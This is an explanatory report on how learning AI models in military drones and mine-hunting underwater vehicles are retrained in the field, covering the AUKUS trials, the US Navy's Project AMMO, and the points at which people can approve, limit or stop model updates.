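# Human control and verification of learning AI models in military autonomous systems

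## What is a learning AI model in a military vehicle?

Many military drones and uncrewed ground vehicles carry AI models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers learned from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Some of these models find tanks, mines or people in camera images. Others help to fly or drive the vehicle. Engineers can change a model's behaviour by training it on new examples, which changes the numbers. Armed forces have begun to do this within a day, and in some trials during flight. Retraining is useful against an enemy who keeps changing equipment, but the model on a vehicle may no longer be the one that people tested and approved. This makes human control (the ability of people to decide, foresee, limit and stop what a system does) harder to establish.

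A small, unarmed surveillance drone can search woodland for tanks, and armies already practise this. In an exercise that the Australian Department of Defence (2026) described in June, soldiers launched up to six drones at a time over Salisbury Plain in southern England. The drones split up the area, scanned it and sent images to an operator's device. In such a search, the enemy might bring in an armoured vehicle that appears in none of the images the drone's AI model learned from.

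### Weights and training

The drone carries a target recognition model, which finds and labels objects in sensor data. Such models are usually neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculations, each passing its results to the next. Numbers called weights set how much each result counts. A model for images can have hundreds of millions of weights, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and they generally have no plain meaning in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. People therefore can't find out what the model will label as a tank by reading its weights, and have to test it on pictures instead.

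To train the model, developers gather images, mark the tanks in them, and divide them into training, validation and test data. The training program runs a training image through the model, compares the answer with the mark, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Developers use the validation data, which do not change the weights, to adjust the training and decide when to stop. They set aside the test data, typically 10 to 30 percent of the images, until the model is finished.

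A model that has merely memorised its training images will do badly on separate test images, which is why developers split the collection. The split gives much less protection against a collection that is too narrow. If every image comes from one summer exercise, the test images have the same sunshine and vehicles as the training images, so a high score is weak evidence of how the model will perform in winter.

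### Misses and false alarms

When the model detects something, it draws a box around it on the image and adds a label, such as "tank", and a score. The software reports the detection only if the score passes a threshold. Suppose the drone passes over 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them tanks. The model reports 60 tanks, of which 40 are real and 20 are false alarms, and it misses the other 10 real tanks. Recall, the share of real tanks that the model found, is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. Precision, the share of its reports that were right, is 40 out of 60, or about 67 percent. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 vehicles that it classified correctly, is 97 percent. Accuracy is almost useless here because a model that never reported a tank would still reach 95 percent.

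Precision also depends on how common tanks are where the drone flies. In an area with only 5 tanks among 1,000 vehicles, the same model finds 4 of them and, at the same error rate on other vehicles, raises about 21 false alarms. Its precision drops to 16 percent, although its weights have not changed. Readers of a published precision figure therefore need to know how common tanks were in the test.

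Lowering the threshold detects more tanks but also produces more false alarms. The best threshold depends on the mission. A scouting unit can tolerate false alarms if a person filters them out, but a weapon that fires on a false alarm may kill someone.

### When the world stops resembling the training data

The unfamiliar vehicle is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review of the research, distinguishes semantic shifts from covariate shifts. In a semantic shift, the drone encounters a kind of object that was not in its training data. In a covariate shift, the kinds of object are the same but look different, as when snow covers a familiar tank.

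Ordinary classifiers have trouble with new vehicle types. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that they have to put every input into one of the classes they trained on. The last layer usually divides 100 percent among the known labels, with no share for "none of these". The classifier may therefore label the new vehicle a truck or a tank from the drone's own side, possibly with a high score. A detector can also treat the vehicle as background and report nothing. Researchers have built models that try to reject unknown objects, but this is hard because the range of things a model may never have seen is enormous.

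A European test gives some idea of the size of the gap. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of ready-made detectors, trained on public, non-military images, on new military footage from France and Norway. The footage included T-62 and T-72 tanks, snow, rain, and trees in the way. The detectors only had to find "vehicles" and "persons", not tell a tank from a car. The best of them approached 30 percent average precision, a score that combines precision and recall across thresholds, where 100 percent is perfect. This result doesn't show how well a military model performs on vehicles it was trained on, but it supports the paper's conclusion that training on images from the military setting is still crucial.

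The obvious fix is for engineers to collect and label images of the new vehicle, then train the model further on them. Similar kinds of adaptation can work. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used generated images to help adapt vehicle detectors to new regions. The adapted detectors scored 4 to 23 percent higher than detectors trained only on the original region.

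Retraining can also do harm, because the same weights process every kind of image and a change that improves results on one kind can worsen them on another. When Liezenga and colleagues trained their detectors further on civilian drone images from Chinese cities, results improved on the aerial footage and got worse on the ground footage. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so viewpoint may not fully explain the difference.

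### Four ways to retrain

The simplest arrangement is to retrain the model at a base between missions. The drone lands, people label its images, a computer retrains the model on them, someone checks it, and the crew installs it. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has built a system called ANVIL that soldiers use to develop their own recognition models. According to Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare*, the equipment can adapt to new targets within 24 hours, and three Army units are now receiving it. Dstl's *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*, an April 2026 account of a mine-finding trial at an Essex base, describes the retraining as rapid but doesn't state how long it takes.

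A team near the front can retrain a drone's model while the drone is flying. The drone sends images to a ground station, where the team retrains the model and sends the new weights back by radio. Dstl's *UK and US research labs conduct back-to-back AI demonstrations* reported in January 2023 that a joint British and American team had done something like this with a swarm of UK drones in late 2022, retraining the algorithms at the ground station and updating the model in flight. A person can still check the retrained model before it is sent to the drone, but during a mission they may have minutes for a check that would take hours at a base.

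A drone with a powerful enough computer could also retrain its model on board and send a short summary of the new model's performance to a person on the ground. It would keep flying with the old weights until that person approved the new ones. This would suit places where jamming leaves too little bandwidth to send images, but the approver could judge the new model only from what the drone transmits. Labeling is also difficult because the onboard software has no sure way to identify an unfamiliar vehicle unless a person supplies the label.

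In online learning, the model changes its own weights during use, without a separate approval and release step. The clearest examples come from steering, where the model predicts where the vehicle will be a moment later and the sensors then measure where it is, so the model gets its corrections automatically. In *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026) loaded a four-rotor drone with a payload equal to 35 percent of its weight, and the drone adapted its model of its own motion on board while following a set path. Their method changes only a small add-on to each layer and keeps the original weights frozen, so if something goes wrong, setting the add-ons to zero restores the original model.

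DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wants a similar ability for military platforms. Its *Learning Introspective Control* programme aims to develop systems that detect when a damaged or modified vehicle behaves unexpectedly and update its control rules in real time. These systems would keep the operator informed, which gives the operator much less control than requiring their approval would.

Online learning can run on a computer outside the vehicle. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), a workstation off the drone ran the learning loop and sent commands 50 times a second. During an inspection task in the draught of a fan, flight time fell from 12 seconds with version 0 of the steering program to 7 seconds with version 10. Even when engineers are next to the computer, it can update the program without their approval, so where the training happens does not determine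 who approves the result.

In-flight retraining is best understood broadly, as retraining and replacing a model while the vehicle is on a mission, wherever the training computer is. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) used the phrase "live retraining at the edge of models in flight" to describe a trial by the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. "Edge" means computing close to where the data arise, which could be on a processor inside the drone or on a computer in a tent. The release does not specify which, or who approved the new model. The War Zone's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo* interpreted the phrase to mean that new algorithms were sent to the drones mid-mission, and noted that details were limited.

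### Recognising, steering and firing

A faulty recognition model gives the operator wrong information about the scene, and a faulty steering model sends the drone into a tree or outside its permitted area. Neither model alone makes the decision to fire. Dstl's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* describes a 2024 trial in which a team retrained AI and put it onto the drones, while a human operator was responsible for locating, disabling and destroying targets. The model still affects the operator's choice, because someone who relies on the screen never considers a tank that the model missed and may not double-check a label with a high score.

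The US Department of Defense guidebook similarly distinguishes autonomy from AI. Autonomy means delegating a task to a machine, and AI is one way for the machine to carry it out. A drone can use many learned models without having the authority to attack anything.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selects the target. The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* cites "fire and forget" missiles, which home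 in on a chosen target by themselves, as the standard example.

The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a particular model of tank. An operator who picks out four tanks on a screen is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the same operator sends a weapon to attack any T-72 it finds in a valley, the weapon is autonomous. The model's weights then determine what counts as a T-72, so retraining the model changes what the weapon will attack. The unarmed surveillance drone falls outside the directive, even if its reports guide somebody else's missile. These are American definitions, and states still dispute what "meaningful human control" over weapons should require.

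### Where a person can exercise control

People can intervene at six points in the life of such a system:

- Design. Engineers and commanders settle what the system is able to do at all, including whether it can fire without confirmation and what the operator sees.
- Data. Someone chooses and labels the examples. In the June 2026 exercise, the models improved through repeated rounds of identification and confirmation. If those confirmations served as labels, the soldier at the screen was also teaching the model, mistakes included.
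- Release of an update. A person compares the new model with the old one and allows or refuses the change. The British and American team behind the 2022 trial wrote model cards for this kind of choice, short descriptions of each model's strengths and weaknesses.
- Launch. A commander decides where the vehicle goes, for how long, and for what purpose.
- Engagement. An operator selects or confirms the target, unless the weapon is autonomous.
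- Abort. An operator calls off the attack or switches a function off, which takes a working link and enough time to react.

Retraining can change the order of these points. When a model is retrained at a base, it is released before launch, so the commander can know which model is going out. When an update is sent by radio, the release comes after launch, so the decision to launch was based on a model that is no longer on board. Online learning has no release. If jamming then cuts the link, the operator can neither confirm a target nor abort, leaving only the limits that the designers built in and the commander set before launch.

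## What did the AUKUS trials of in-flight retraining show?

The best-known claims of in-flight retraining come from the AUKUS partners, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since 2023 they have held trials, mostly under a project called Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies, in which they develop AI models together and run them on one another's vehicles. The trials are good evidence that engineers working beside soldiers can retrain a target recognition model in the field and load it onto an ally's drone. No accuracy figure from any of the trials appears to be public, so they provide very weak evidence of how well the retrained models worked.

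### Upavon, April 2023

The first trial took place at Upavon, an airfield in Wiltshire, with more than 70 military staff, civilian officials and contractors. A swarm of surveillance drones had to detect and track military vehicles in real time. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), Britain supplied the Blue Bear Ghost drone and Australia the Boeing/Insitu CT220. The ground vehicles were a British Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior infantry carrier, an uncrewed Viking, a hired Abbot self-propelled gun and an OT-90. The OT-90 was the closest to an enemy vehicle, as The War Zone identified it as a Czechoslovak-made relative of the Soviet BMP-1. The ministry listed the air and ground vehicles together, so it isn't clear whether the Viking was a target, carried sensors, or both.

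During the trial, the teams updated their models to include new targets, shared the models among the three countries, and retrained them as the mission changed. Hugh Jeffrey, an Australian deputy secretary of defence, said he had seen models "rapidly updated at the tactical edge to incorporate new targets". Neither he nor the ministry named the new targets. The public accounts contain no mention of a real or simulated strike, and little about the operators except that they flew different countries' drones and worked with the researchers on the models.

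Britain and Australia both announced "world firsts", including the live retraining of models in flight and the exchange of models between allies. For the same event, the US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* claimed only "several firsts for the trilateral", meaning things the three countries had not done together before.

The American wording is easier to defend. Defense Daily's *U-2 Spy Plane Receives Software Code Update In-Flight* (2020) reported that the US Air Force had changed the target recognition algorithms on a U-2 spy plane during a flight in October 2020. Engineers could have prepared that update before take-off, so it doesn't establish who first retrained a model during a mission. The late-2022 trial, in which a British and American team retrained and updated a drone swarm's model mid-flight, is a much closer precedent. Dstl reported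 it in January 2023, four months before the Upavon announcement. If that report was accurate, Upavon was either the first time three countries did this together or the first time anyone did it in a particular way that the ministry didn't explain.

The joint work on models was older still. Ripple, writing for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, described an October 2021 demonstration in which the British and American laboratories jointly developed, trained and deployed learning algorithms. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it involved 15 algorithms, 12 data sets and five automated workflows for training and retraining. A "world first" in this field can only mean the first to be announced publicly, because an air force that had done the same thing in secret would have had no reason to dispute the claim.

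### TORVICE, late 2023

The second trial, Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE), tested robotic ground vehicles under attack at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia. Unarmed British and American vehicles represented autonomous launchers on long-range strike missions, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024). Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with satellite navigation. The vehicles had to finish their missions and stay connected to the network. One of the missions was scouting a route, according to the British account, *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* (2024).

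None of the three governments mentioned retraining, an exchange of models, or what the operators did in TORVICE, and none named any targets. The trial is therefore not evidence about retraining, even though it appears in the same series. It is still relevant to whether in-flight retraining would work in a war, because an update sent by radio needs a working link, which an enemy would try to cut with electronic warfare. But the governments did not report any attempt to send a new model to a vehicle under jamming, which would have tested this directly.

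Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, said in US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) that the teams had done "rigorous red teaming", which means attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses. Officials did not disclose those weaknesses or say how many missions the vehicles completed, so outsiders cannot tell how well the vehicles performed.

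### Project Convergence, early 2024

Only the trial at Project Convergence, an exercise hosted by the US Army, has a public step-by-step account of a person's role between detection and strike. The account comes from the US Department of Defense and appeared in Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*. A British RedKite drone detected the opposing force's positions with the help of a plug-in for the Tactical Assault Kit, a map application. Another drone took detailed images to confirm the positions. The detections and images went to an operations centre, where a uniformed "AI officer" provided oversight before an Australian XT-8 drone carried out a simulated strike.

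This arrangement has merit because the officer could compare the first detection with a second drone's images and had to make a decision before a strike. How much control this gave the officer depends on what the officer saw, how long they had to decide, and whether they ever refused a strike, none of which the department reported. It also depends on whether the officer knew that the team had been changing the models that produced the detections.

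Dstl described the drones in stronger terms, as allowing an operator to "locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground". The Australian Department of Defence (2024) wrote of targets "for simulated strike", and the Americans also described the strike as simulated, so the destruction was presumably simulated too. Dstl also called the trial "the first use of autonomy and AI sensing systems" in real-time military conditions, which is hard to reconcile with Upavon, where AI-enabled drones had already tracked military vehicles in real time. Dstl said that AUKUS work keeps "context-appropriate meaningful human control" but did not explain what the context required.

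Dstl wrote that an AUKUS AI team "retrained and deployed AI onto the platforms". BlueBear, a subsidiary of the Swedish arms company Saab, supplied the RedKite and Ghost drones and the mission software. According to the company's release, carried in sUAS News' *Saab’s Autonomous Swarm technology used in landmark AUKUS trial* (2024), the team used them to retrain and deploy algorithms rapidly. The release also said that the software can "hot-swap" AI from any supplier and that one operator can command a mixed swarm. Saab was advertising a product, and it didn't report how many drones the operator had or how many detections the operator missed. It did report that some 40 staff from BlueBear and Dstl supported the month-long deployment. A frontline unit retraining its own models would have far fewer specialists.

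Sablon gave the only figure for speed in the whole series. She described collecting data, training, testing and adapting to unexpected threats "in less than 10-hours at the edge" as a huge milestone. She had just been describing the partnership's goals, so there is some doubt about whether the team had done this or hoped to. The figure is still impressive next to the 24 hours that Dstl gives for its ANVIL system, and it includes some testing. But a nine-hour cycle would be longer than the flight of many small drones. Their new model would not be ready until the next sortie, so the retraining would not be in-flight.

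### Talisman Sabre 2025 and the Army Warfighting Experiment 2026

In July 2025 the partners took the technology to Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in Australia. The targets this time were part of an amphibious landing that the forces had to detect, disrupt and delay in the Shoalwater Bay Training Area. The Australian Department of Defence reported that the forces used autonomous vehicles in the air, on land and at sea, but did not name the types. People carried out simulated strikes and reconnaissance under the direction of a military headquarters. In the department's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026), David Nockels, who leads this work for Australia, confirmed that the vehicles ran models the three countries had developed together. Neither account mentions retraining.

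In the same exercise, the partners used jointly developed algorithms on a crewed P-8A patrol aircraft to analyse signals from sonobuoys, which are floating listening devices. According to the department's summary, the algorithms helped forces find and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. The summary doesn't give times with or without the algorithms, or a count of false contacts, so readers can't check the comparison.

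The woodland search over Salisbury Plain was part of the British Army's annual Warfighting Experiment in March 2026. It used six drones, up from two in earlier exercises. The operators received areas of interest and mission profiles, then launched the drones to look for targets. It rained almost throughout, making conditions harder than at a summer airfield. Hing-Wah Kwok of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group told the Australian Department of Defence that the ability to "retrain new models in the field" and swap them quickly with allies was a "force multiplier". The work ended with assessed missions to test the operators and the limits of the technology, but the department did not publish the assessments.

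The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) adds a timetable and describes some of the labour involved. Preparation and planning took the first two weeks, and in the third the three countries took turns flying missions. They also worked on common rules for what a swarm may and may not do before it takes action, though the Army did not publish the rules. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards said the team had put in "a significant number of images of battlefield items" and called it "a mammoth task". Announcements of rapid retraining tend to omit this work. A computer may be able to adjust a model in hours or less, but somebody still has to collect the images and label them correctly. Soldiers doing this while tired and in bad weather will make mistakes that the model then learns.

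### Where did the retraining happen?

The official phrases are short and fit more than one arrangement. A "yes" in the table means only that the wording fits that arrangement; it isn't evidence that anyone used it.

| Trial and source | Wording | On the ground, between flights | On the ground, during a flight | On board the drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upavon, UK Ministry of Defence | "live retraining of models in flight" | No | Yes | Yes |
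| Upavon, Australian Department of Defence | "live retraining at the edge of models in flight" | No | Yes, on a nearby computer | Yes |
| Upavon, US Department of Defense | "live collaborative retraining of models in flight" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Project Convergence, Dstl | "retrained and deployed AI onto the platforms" | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Project Convergence, Australian Department of Defence | "a core team on the ground working on AI models" | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
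| Warfighting Experiment, Australian Department of Defence | "retrain new models in the field" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2023 phrases are ambiguous because a model on a flying drone is "in flight" whether the training computer is on the drone or on the ground. Read literally, they would even cover online learning. In Dstl's 2024 phrase, a team retrained the models and then put them onto the drones. This suggests that the training computer was on the ground, but the drones could have been parked at the time. Dstl may have left out the detail because it no longer thought it important, not because the partners had abandoned in-flight updates.

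At Upavon, the models were most likely retrained at a ground station and then updated over the radio. Somebody had to label the new targets, and Jeffrey described researchers and operators developing, testing and evaluating the models together. The 2022 forerunner also worked this way. It used "deployed tactical high-performance computers", according to Space War's *US UK partnership demonstrates artificial intelligence technology*. These are powerful machines taken into the field. There is no good reason to think any drone in these trials retrained its own recognition model without people involved.

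The distinction matters for human control because a person at a ground station can refuse to send the new model. The British ministry wrote that the Upavon teams applied "test and evaluation processes", so somebody probably looked at the new models. But the ministry did not describe the tests or report whether any model failed them.

It is also unclear how much of the updating was retraining. The 2022 toolbox let soldiers select AI tools for a mission, and BlueBear's software can swap one model for another. An observer could not distinguish a drone that received a stored model already trained to recognise the OT-90 from one whose model the team had just retrained to do so. A stored model is much easier to control, because people can spend weeks testing it beforehand. The ministry did state that the teams retrained models at Upavon. The American reference to "on-the-fly adjustments" in 2024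 is vaguer, and could mean new weights, a new detection threshold or a new flight path.

### What the governments have not published

Suppose the team at Upavon retrained a model to recognise the OT-90. To judge whether that was an improvement, an outsider would need to know how many OT-90s the model found before and after, and whether it still recognised the Warrior, another tracked infantry carrier. No such results are public for any trial in the series. The gaps, with the closest available information, are these:

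- Accuracy before and after retraining. Dstl wrote in 2024 of "significant improvements" since Upavon, and gave no measure of them.
- The number of new examples. The British Army explained that AI needs thousands of images to become reliable, which describes training in general. There is no count for any update.
- Time taken. Sablon's figure of under ten hours covers a whole cycle, with no breakdown into labelling, training and testing.
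- False alarms. A team can make a model find more OT-90s by letting it report almost anything with tracks, and only a false-alarm count would expose this.
- Who approved the release. The AI officer at Project Convergence oversaw a strike. Nobody has identified a person who approved a retrained model before it went onto a drone.
- Test conditions. Upavon had at least five types of ground vehicle, and the 2026 experiment had woodland and rain. Flying heights, distances and camouflage are unknown, as is whether the people retraining the models knew where the targets were.

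A parliamentary question to the Ministry of Defence in June 2026 about the full scope of the project did not fill these gaps. The minister's reply, Pollard's *AUKUS* (2026), listed the project's aims as joint development, better resilience and dependability, and systems that work together, but gave no results. No technical paper or laboratory report on the trials appears to be public either. The general reason, Nockels said in his webinar, is that much of the work is classified.

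It is reasonable to keep some of this secret, because a table of the vehicles a model misses would help an enemy choose which ones to use. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the number of images in an update, the hours spent testing it, or the role of the person who approved it. Governments could publish all three without revealing a weakness in any particular model, and publishing the approver's role would show whether anyone was in charge of the change.

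## How is a fielded model retrained and updated?

The AUKUS governments announced that they had retrained models but gave few details of how. The US Navy's Project AMMO, a system for retraining the target recognition models on mine-hunting underwater drones, is better documented. Navy officers and the companies that supply the software have both described parts of it.

Any force that updates models in service follows much the same cycle. People record data, choose what to keep, label it, train the model and test it. They then compress the model to fit the vehicle's computer, sign it, transmit it and install it. After that, they monitor it and restore the old version if the new one performs worse.

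### Recording, choosing and labelling

Suppose the enemy has laid a new kind of mine in a harbour, and an underwater drone surveys the harbour with side-scan sonar, which makes pictures of the seabed from echoes. The drone stores the pictures with its position and its model's version number. A commander decides where the drone goes, and therefore which parts of the seabed end up in the training data.

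Armed forces also hold trials just to record data, because on an ordinary mission nobody knows for certain what each picture shows. Britain did this at Portland Harbour in its third WINTERMUTE trial, according to the UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air*, published in May 2025. The trial involved around 200 scientists, along with military staff, companies, and partners from the United States and Australia. Over five days they recorded visual, infrared and radar data from ships, ground vehicles, and crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Engineers are to use the data to develop and validate target recognition models.

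The organisers of such a trial know which boat is where, so they can label the pictures reliably. But five days in one harbour offer little variety in weather or sea state, so it is safer to hold back all the pictures from certain days or vessels for the test.

A survey can produce thousands of pictures of empty sand, so an engineer usually writes a rule for which to keep, such as every picture in which the model reported a mine or had low confidence. Navy sailors review images from the drones, though Bloomberg reported in 2024 that models had mostly taken over the slow work of telling fish traps from explosives. A sailor who sees only the pictures selected by such a rule can correct the model's false alarms but will never see a mine that it missed with high confidence. Nobody labels that mine, and the retrained model will probably miss it again. One remedy is to also show the sailors a random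 sample of the rejected pictures. Bloomberg did not report whether the Navy does this.

A person then marks the mines in the chosen pictures, which is slow and expensive. A developer of drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", said in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that the hard part was having enough data that people had properly labelled and cleaned, and that label quality mattered far more than model quality. To save time, a model can draw the boxes first and a person can correct them. This works well when a box is in the wrong place, but less well when the model has missed an object, because a tired person tends to check only the boxes already drawn. With sonar, the labeller may not know what the object is either, and somebody may have to send a diver or a camera to find out.

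### Training without forgetting

An engineer decides which pictures to train on, how many of the weights to change and when to stop. The quickest option is to train the existing model further on pictures of the new mine alone. This often damages the model, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. If none of the new pictures shows an old mine, training does not penalise mistakes on old mines and can overwrite the weights the model needed to recognise those mines.

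A toy model with a single weight, *w*, illustrates this. Its error is (*w* − 2)² on the old mines and (*w* − 6)² on the new mine. The original training settled on *w* = 2, where the error is 0 on the old mines and 16 on the new one. Retraining on the new mine alone moves *w* to 6, where the error is 16 on the old mines and 0 on the new one. Training on both in equal shares settles on *w* = 4, with an error of 4 on each. A real model has millions of weights, so some setting usually handles both kinds of mine well, but training is unlikely to find it unless something in the training still represents the old mines.

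The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing a stored sample of old pictures with the new ones. It is simple and tends to work, but the old pictures must be available where the training happens. A team near the front may not have them, and an ally may not be allowed to have them.

Engineers who don't have the old pictures can penalize changes to the weights that mattered most for the old mines. In the toy model, adding a penalty of 3(*w* − 2)² while training on the new mine gives *w* = 3. The error on the old mines is then 1, but the error on the new mine is 9, because the penalty that reduces forgetting also limits learning. Engineers can also train a removable add-on, as Altawaitan and Atanasov did with their four-rotor drone, but the combined model can still miss old mines while the add-on is switched on.

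Another way around the problem is to keep separate models for separate places. Thomas Robinson, chief operating officer of the software company Domino Data Lab, told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic might have to move to the Strait of Hormuz and find Iranian ones (Stone, 2026, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*). If the Navy keeps a model for each place, training on Iranian mines can't harm the Baltic model. But somebody has to load the right model, and the Hormuz model might not recognize a Russian-made mine in the strait.

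### From the test to the vehicle

Because none of these remedies is certain to work, engineers test the retrained model on old mines as well as new ones. A person should then decide whether it is good enough to release. Software can also make this decision by approving any model whose score reaches a set threshold. In that case, people exercised their judgment earlier, perhaps by months, when they chose the threshold and the test pictures.

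The computer on a small vehicle has little memory and power to spare, so engineers also compress the model, often by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 50 million weights takes up 200 megabytes at four bytes per weight, and 50 megabytes at one byte. The rounding shifts the model's scores slightly, which matters most for objects that score close to the threshold, such as a half-buried mine. Engineers should therefore repeat tests of the full-size model on the compressed version that the drone runs. In Project AMMO, the company Latent AI supplied the software that fits models to the vehicles and delivers updates to them. Latent AI's *Faster Threat Detection* does not compare the models' accuracy before and after compression.

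Next, someone signs the file. The signing program computes a short fingerprint of the model and seals it with a secret key. The vehicle uses a matching public key to check that the file came from the key's holder and that nobody has changed it since. This stops an enemy from loading their own model onto the vehicle, but it doesn't show that the model works well. Signing can still be the firmest point of human control in the cycle, since a vehicle that accepts only signed models can't run one that the key's holder refused to sign. If the training software holds the key and signs automatically, no person approves the model at this step.

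After transmission, the vehicle checks the signature, stores the new model beside the old one and can test it on a few stored pictures with known answers. The operator should choose when to switch, preferably between search areas rather than halfway through one, so that a single model searches each whole area.

### Watching for drift and going back

Conditions then drift from the training data, as when a drone moves from sand to rock. Fiddler AI, another AMMO supplier, makes software to monitor this drift. According to the company's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%*, the software tracks how incoming images differ from the training images. It also plots images as points, with similar images close together, so a cluster far from the others is a sign of something unfamiliar.

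Such monitoring can't measure accuracy, because nobody has labelled the new pictures yet. The model may still work well on the unfamiliar seabed, and it may miss mines on a familiar one without triggering an alarm. A developer therefore has to look at the pictures and decide whether to retrain the model.

If the new model proves worse and the old weights are still on board, the operator can switch back to them. This is quick, but it doesn't undo what the new model has already done. For example, ships may already be using a channel where the faulty model found nothing. The Navy then has to repeat the search of every stretch that version covered, which it can do only if the drone recorded which version was running where.

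### Why the radio link decides where training happens

Over a link that carries 1 megabit per second, a 50-megabyte model takes 400 seconds to send, or about 7 minutes, because each byte is 8 bits. Sending 2,000 images of 2 megabytes each, or 4,000 megabytes in total, takes almost 9 hours, which is 80 times as long.

It therefore makes sense to train close to where the images are and move the model instead of the images. A crew can recover the vehicle, copy the images from its disk, retrain the model on a ship or at a base, and send the updated model by radio to every other vehicle in the area. Dstl pairs its ANVIL recognition system with a ground control station, so soldiers can work this way. Training on board avoids sending the images at all, but then people ashore can't label them.

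The compromise is for the drone to send less data. If it picks out 100 full images, sending them takes about 27 minutes. If it instead cuts a 50-kilobyte patch around each suspicious object, sending all 2,000 patches takes about 13 minutes. But the old model chooses the patches, so the people who label them have the blind spot described above, and it is worse here because they can't check the rest of the disk.

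Sending a model under water takes much longer, because radio hardly travels through seawater and links that use sound are slow. At 10 kilobits per second, the 50-megabyte model would take about 11 hours. Bloomberg reported that the Navy instead sends new models to its drones when they surface, so it doesn't have to take them out of the sea. The images seem to be collected after the drones return. In Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, Commander Eli Ford said that when the vehicles came back, the Navy needed to update their software with what they had just learned.

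Domino's software runs in a government section of Amazon's cloud, so the images presumably go on from the ship to a data centre. Even nine hours of sending is a small part of a six-day cycle, but it would leave almost no time for training or testing in the cycle of under ten hours that Kimberly Sablon described for the AUKUS team.

### Project AMMO

Domino Data Lab says the name stands for Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations, though two other suppliers spell it out differently. The project began in 2022, when the Navy asked the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, to help with recognition models that adapted too slowly to new waters and new enemy tactics. The unit posted the requirement on 31 May 2022, according to Fiddler AI. It reviewed 30 proposals, according to Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026), and chose five companies: Arize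 AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI, and Weights & Biases. Bloomberg reported that their contracts were worth up to $7.5 million.

The Navy used the system at an exercise in autumn 2023. Ford described a full cycle in which the team collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators. Verdict (2024) reported that all five companies had their parts working by April 2024.

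Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit told Bloomberg that the technology had halved the time needed to search the seabed for mines, and that missions took two fewer days and needed 10 fewer sailors. These are real benefits, especially if the sailors would otherwise be in a minefield. But part of the saving comes from people looking at fewer pictures. The remaining sailors depend more on the model, so a bad update is more dangerous than it was when they reviewed all the footage themselves.

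Domino won a $16.5 million award in 2025 under a programme to speed up purchases of new technology, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). In April 2026 the Navy gave it a further contract worth $16.6 million for the first year, with four optional years that could bring the total to about $99.7 million by April 2031, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026). The Navy has so far committed to about a sixth of that total.

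The official notice describes the purchase as software to sustain and improve systems "throughout the Department of War" and does not mention AMMO or mines. The link to AMMO comes from Stone and from Domino, which wrote in August that the contract would take the technology beyond mine-hunting. Stone reported that the software could speed up the clearing of Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz.

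### How much faster did updates become?

The best-known figure comes from the autumn 2023 exercise. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reported that the time needed for model updates fell by 97 percent, from six months to a few days. The suppliers have since published several other figures. Domino Data Lab's *Case Study*, a preview on another company's website, has the same title and story as Domino's own page but lists longer times, so it is probably an older version.

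| Before | After | What it measures | Who states it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Under a week | Deploying a model | Major Nick Ksiazek, the project's leader, to Bloomberg |
| 6 months | A few days | Updating a model | The Defense Innovation Unit, in Verdict; the Navy and the unit, in Defense Daily |
| 6 months | 2 weeks | Deploying a model | Domino Data Lab, in the preview |
| 12 months | 2 weeks | Retraining a model | Domino Data Lab, in the preview |
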